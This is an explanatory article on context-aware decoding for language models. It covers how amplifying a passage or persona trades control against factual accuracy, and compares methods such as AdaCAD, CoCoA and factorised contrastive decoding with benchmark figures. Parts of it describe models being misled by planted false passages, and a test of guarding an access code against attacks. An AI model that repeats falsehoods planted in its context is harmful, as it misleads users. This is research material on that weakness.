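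False passages mislead capable models even without amplification. In tests by Hagström and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 84.2% of Natural Questions correctly when given the right passage. When given a false one, it answered only 25.3% correctly and repeated the passage's false answer in 54.2% of cases. Lou and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B similarly easy to mislead on NQ-Swap, and steering it towards the passage made this worse.

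Such results may not fully apply to real documents, because researchers usually create the false passages by swapping one name for another. A passage about Arkansas's season that suddenly credits Duke may be easier to doubt than a coherent article with an honest mistake. Hagström and colleagues found that some methods made models follow almost every false statement in a set of single-sentence examples, but brought no comparable improvement on longer, more realistic texts.

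Amplification can also remove a useful warning. In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, a passage gives the currency of the United Kingdom as the Swedish krona. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B correctly replied that the currency is the pound sterling, not the krona, which alerted the reader to a problem with the passage. With a multiplier of 2, the model stated that the currency is the Swedish krona. Anand and colleagues count the first answer as a failure and the second as a success, which makes sense for a measure of faithfulness to the passage.

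In the Starbucks example, the unsteered model made the same kind of objection and was wrong. It still named Kevin Johnson as the head of the company because its stored knowledge was out of date. The same multiplier that corrected this mistake also made the model accept the krona.

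## How can guidance be limited without losing control?

Developers can limit guidance by barring unlikely tokens or by lowering the strength where the context suggests guidance is unnecessary. Both approaches prevent some of the damage from a high fixed strength, but neither checks whether a statement is true. Most published methods are also designed to make a model follow a document, so anyone who amplifies a persona still has to choose a strength by testing, and has to test factual accuracy separately.

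### Barring unlikely tokens

Li, Holtzman and colleagues devised the plausibility cut-off for contrastive decoding, and Mu and colleagues added it to guided system prompts. At each step, it bars every token whose probability under the ordinary prompt is below a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most probable token's.

In the earlier comedy example, "science fiction" has a probability of 80% with the context, so the bar is 8%. This excludes "comedy" (3%) but keeps "thriller" (17%). At λ = 1, the exclusion raises the probability of "science fiction" from 37% to about 71%.

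| Continuation, with the cut-off | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| science fiction | 82% | 71% | 56% | 39% |
| thriller | 18% | 29% | 44% | 61% |
| comedy | barred | barred | barred | barred |

The cut-off limits which tokens can be chosen, but guidance still reweights the remaining tokens as before. By λ = 3, "thriller" has overtaken "science fiction" because the context raised its probability more.

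The rule protects best where one token has nearly all the probability. After "unic", the model gives "orn" about 99%, so any other token would need almost 10% to pass the cut-off. The other tokens share only about 1%, so none of them can break the word, however high λ is. If the fused words and random strings in *Context Steering* did come from such low-probability tokens, a cut-off should prevent most of them.

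The cut-off is weakest when the model has little information about a fact, because many false options then pass it. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability, about 0.27%. The user has mentioned a love of Christmas, which makes 25 December five times as likely as any other date. Its probability is now about 1.4%, so the cut-off is a tenth of that, about 0.14%, and every date passes. Each increase of 1 in λ then multiplies the odds of 25 December against any other date by five. Its probability reaches 6% at λ = 1, 26% at λ = 2 and 63% at λ = 3, although raising λ adds no information about the person.

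Mu and colleagues set the cut-off at a tenth and tried strengths up to λ = 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the system prompt despite examples of other tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| Follow checkable instructions in the system prompt | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Guard an access code against attacks | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
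| Handle handwritten requests, many of which conflict with the prompt | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 |

Scores on a fifth test, on following simple rules under pressure, hardly changed. Guidance also made little difference to a version of the model that the researchers had trained further on realistic system prompts. That version followed 84.0% of the checkable instructions with ordinary prompting and 83.4% with guidance at λ = 1.

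So the cut-off preserves control. The five tests don't show whether it also prevents fabrication, because none measures factual accuracy and none of the strengths went above 1. Mu and colleagues credit the cut-off itself with only "modest gains".

### Over-correction

When a fixed strength spoils an answer that the model would have got right, researchers call it over-correction.

In *ADACAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested context-aware decoding on passages that agreed with the model. They asked Llama-3-70B 500 questions and edited each passage to contain the model's own answer. The model then gave that answer 88.2% of the time with ordinary prompting, but only 64.0% of the time with context-aware decoding at λ = 1.

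Wang and colleagues found that guidance reordered the 20 most likely tokens about as much when the passage agreed with the model's own answer as when it contradicted that answer. In principle, agreement should have had less effect, because a passage that only confirms the answer should leave the probabilities almost unchanged, with little for guidance to amplify.

Other researchers have found over-correction, but its size varies a lot. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B's accuracy on TriviaQA with supporting passages fell from 85.5% to 71.4%. In the same setting, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, report a fall from 86.1% to 48.9%. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's attention whether the passage and the model conflict. Using ordinary decoding when the classifier predicts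 no conflict kept accuracy on these questions at 86.1%.

Some answers marked wrong under strong guidance are not false. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports what three models wrote as strength rose to λ = 1. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama-3-8B correctly named Sudan but went on copying from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and gave "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web pages. An exact-match score counts all of these as equally wrong, so the large drops in score exaggerate how much guidance damages factual accuracy.

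### Letting the strength vary by token

AdaCAD, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, sets a new λ for every token:

λ = Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the context

To calculate this divergence, the method averages the two distributions, measures how far each one is from the average, and takes the mean of the two results. The divergence is 0 if the two passes agree exactly and 1 if they have no likely tokens in common, so the strength never exceeds 1.

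In the comedy example, the divergence is about 0.02, because nearly all the probability stays on the same tokens. The probability of "comedy" therefore rises from 3% to 3.2%, whereas a fixed λ = 1 would raise it to 47%. Under this method, a large relative change in a token's probability has little effect if the token remains unlikely.

The table shows how often Llama-3-70B gave the passage's answer.

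| Decoding | Passage contradicts the model | Passage agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Fixed λ = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoids nearly all the over-correction, but it also gives up more than half of the gain on contradicting passages.

AdaCAD's effect on truthfulness is smaller than its headline result. Averaged over four models and six sets of questions, it scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary prompting, but one of those sets, NQ-Swap, counts a planted falsehood as the correct answer. On the other five, the average changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the model. AdaCAD mostly makes models agree with false documents more often, without doing much harm when the document is true.

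For long texts, Wang and colleagues had to add a minimum strength of 0.3, because the two passes often barely differ at the start of an answer. In the comedy example, this minimum would raise the probability of "comedy" to about 8%. With this minimum, AdaCAD made Llama-3-70B's summaries more consistent with their sources. On a set of meeting transcripts, the consistency score rose from 76.7 with ordinary prompting to 85.1.

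None of these experiments used a persona, but the earlier toddler example suggests what would happen with one. In that example, the context raises the probability of "like" from 4% to 23%, and λ = 1 raises it to 67%. The divergence between the two passes is about 0.10, so AdaCAD would raise it only to 27%. It would preserve factual accuracy largely by giving up the control the user wanted.

A developer could multiply the divergence by ten, which would restore a strength of about 1 in the toddler example. In the comedy example, λ would still be only about 0.2, and "comedy" would have a probability of 6%. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an obvious weakness is that it can amplify a persona more where the model has less knowledge. In the section on gaps in knowledge, the persona multiplied the odds of a false answer by four for both invented facts. The divergence is about 0.007 for the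 well-known fact and 0.073 for the poorly known one, so the amplification would be about eleven times as strong for the second. A large difference between the passes can mean that the context is doing what the user wants or that the model has too little knowledge to outweigh it, and the divergence doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Choosing between the document and the model

AdaCAD still gives the document at least as much weight as ordinary prompting does. Two later methods can also give it less.

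Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, describe a gate that mixes the two passes. At 0, the model ignores the document, and at 1 it answers as it would with ordinary prompting, so λ stays between −1 and 0 on the scale used here. The gate is meant to open when the passes disagree strongly, when the document makes the model more certain overall, and when one token stands well clear of the next. (The printed formula makes strong disagreement close the gate, the opposite of what the text describes.)

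On the same tests as in the table above, Llama-3-70B reportedly gave the passage's answer 80.8% of the time when the passage contradicted the model's stored answer and 86.6% when the two agreed. Ordinary prompting reached only 51.6% when they conflicted, and closing the gate should have lowered that figure. Mixing alone can hardly explain the rise to 80.8%, because a stored answer that scores higher in both passes also scores higher in every mixture of them.

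Jiang and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They report that CoCoA's public code adds amplification that the paper does not describe, and that its default settings amount to a fixed λ of 0.5. When they retested CoCoA, it did worse on average than ordinary prompting on all four models they tried. For Qwen2.5-7B, exact-match accuracy was 20.9% with CoCoA and 45.0% with ordinary prompting. AdaCAD also did worse than ordinary prompting on three of the four models. CoCoA's original results differ too much from these to be relied on until someone reconciles the two.

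Jiang and colleagues propose Adaptive Regime Routing, which compares the highest probability in each pass at every token. If the pass with the document is more certain, the method amplifies the document's influence by setting λ to the divergence between the passes. Otherwise, it sets λ to the negative of that divergence, which weakens the document's influence.

To test this, they first found out what each model knew by asking about each fact in three ways without a document. They kept the facts that a model consistently got right or wrong, then added a correct or a false passage. The table shows the percentage of true answers with ordinary prompting and with Adaptive Regime Routing.

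| Model | Model wrong, passage right | Model right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 |

The method clearly improves scores in the middle column, which measures truth rather than agreement with the document. Context-aware decoding at λ = 1 scored below 1% in that column for every model. With the method, models still failed to give the true answer in at least two thirds of cases where the passage was false. Three of the four models also made slightly less use of correct passages.

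When a model assigns high confidence to a false answer, the method weakens the influence of a document that would have corrected it. This may be why Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions with genuine passages fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

The method would often weaken a persona by mistake. In the toddler example, the most likely word has a probability of 71% without the context and 38% with it, because the persona makes several phrasings plausible. Under the method, this drop counts as evidence that the context is unreliable, so the probability of "like" would fall from 23% to 20%. The same problem would affect any persona that makes unusual wording more likely. FPPS removes a user's history when a classifier predicts that it will harm a factual answer. This suits personalisation better because the decision depends on the kind of question.

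### Amplifying only the wanted part

Factorised contrastive decoding, the method from *Two Views, Two Strengths*, leaves the strengths fixed but uses more than one. Lee and colleagues run the model on three versions of the prompt. The first is the full prompt, the second reverses the instruction to use the passage, and the third substitutes an unrelated passage. The method then adds two differences to the full prompt's scores:

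guided score = full + λ₁ · (full − reversed instruction) + λ₂ · (full − unrelated passage)

The gains described earlier, on both false and ordinary passages, came from λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5.

The two parts are treated differently because the instruction's effect depends more on whether the passage contradicts the model. The median effect of the instruction was 59% lower when the passage agreed with the model than when it contradicted it, while that of the passage was only 31% lower. Amplifying the instruction therefore disturbs fewer answers that are already right, which leaves more room for error in choosing the strengths. When Lee and colleagues doubled both strengths, the score on ordinary passages was 1.2 points lower than with ordinary sampling, a much smaller loss than context-aware decoding had at λ = 2.

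The method preserves the output's agreement with the document, whether or not the document is accurate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and advise anyone who retrieves passages from sources they don't control to check the passages before using them.

The idea behind it could still be useful for personas. In one experiment, six models had to end a famous quotation with a word other than the usual one. With ordinary sampling, they did this correctly 66.0% of the time on average. With guidance, the average rose to 69.1% when the baseline pass left out the instruction, and to 72.0% when the baseline pass included an instruction to use a different ending. This second baseline differed from the main prompt only in the requested ending, so guidance amplified mainly that difference.

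A developer who wants a child's vocabulary could likewise use a baseline that describes an adult with the same interests, so that the interests largely cancel out of the difference. In the physics lesson that put a black user into a police chase, the developer could amplify the interest in science and keep race in both passes. This would stop guidance from exaggerating the association, but the association would remain in the model. Steering only three attention heads similarly leaves unrelated material out of the steering vector.

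This approach doesn't help when the wanted part causes the error. "I enjoy comedy movies" has no unwanted part to separate out, and the comedy itself led to "Replicant humor".

### Choosing a fixed strength

For a persona or a user description, the most dependable option at present is a fixed strength that a developer has tested. The test should run the same requests at several strengths and score the answers separately for control, factual accuracy and coherence. The control score measures whether the amplification achieves its purpose, such as the right reading level. The developer decides in advance how much loss of accuracy is acceptable for the application, then chooses the strongest setting that stays within that limit and still gives coherent answers.

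These invented scores show why the measures have to stay separate.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, out of 100 | 40 | 58 | 72 | 85 | 90 |
| Factual claims that are correct | 91% | 90% | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Coherence, out of 100 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 90 | 81 |

A developer who accepts a loss of three percentage points in accuracy would set the guidance strength to λ = 1. If the developer instead required only a coherence of at least 75, with no minimum for factual accuracy, the setting would be λ = 3, where more than a third of the claims are false.

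Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned activation steering in this second way. For each of 36 writing styles, they tried a range of strengths at two layers and kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly while average coherence stayed at 75 or above. That floor is stricter than the usual 50 and was sensible for a study of style, but a fluent fabrication can easily pass it. The researchers did not check facts during the search, although they later used the vectors to write summaries, which they could have compared with the source documents.

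Their results also show that a tuned strength can transfer poorly. They tuned on five short general questions for each setting, and many styles became much weaker in summaries and emails. When they combined two tuned vectors, three of their methods gave average coherence scores between 37 and 65. A developer should therefore test the requests, source texts and combinations of contexts that the application will use, and repeat the test for each new model.

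Averaging the measures into a single score would defeat the purpose of a floor. Lee and colleagues chose strengths for the methods they compared by averaging the gains on false and ordinary passages. For context-aware decoding, this led to λ = 1, which improved results on false passages but slightly worsened them on ordinary ones. A rule that allowed no loss on ordinary passages would probably have led to a lower strength.

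The range of strengths tested should include λ = 0, which turns guidance off. Wang and colleagues tuned context-aware decoding separately for five sets of questions and chose 0.25 or 0.5 each time, apparently without testing λ = 0. On all five, Llama-3-8B did better with ordinary prompting than at the tuned strength. On TriviaQA, for example, it scored 85.7% with ordinary prompting and 79.6% at λ = 0.25.

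The factual test should use open-ended questions, not multiple-choice ones. It should cover familiar and obscure subjects, and count both how many claims each answer makes and how many are correct. If the application supplies documents, faithfulness to them needs a separate score. The sample must also be large enough to detect the loss that matters. With 100 independent claims at each strength, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six points, which is too wide to detect a three-point drop. With 1,000 claims, the margin is about two points. None of the studies discussed here chose its strength by a factual floor of this kind, so the only available starting point is the advice from Dong and colleagues to begin between 0.5 and 1.

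The benefit also has to justify the extra computation of a second pass, or of a second and third in factorised contrastive decoding, which takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. AdaCAD saves no computation when it sets λ close to zero, because it needs both passes to calculate λ. If the strongest acceptable setting is very low, a better prompt may achieve as much with a single pass, as may further training if the developer has the resources for it. In the tests by Mu and colleagues, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on checkable instructions from 66.6% to 84.0%, while guidance never raised the original model's score above 77.2%.
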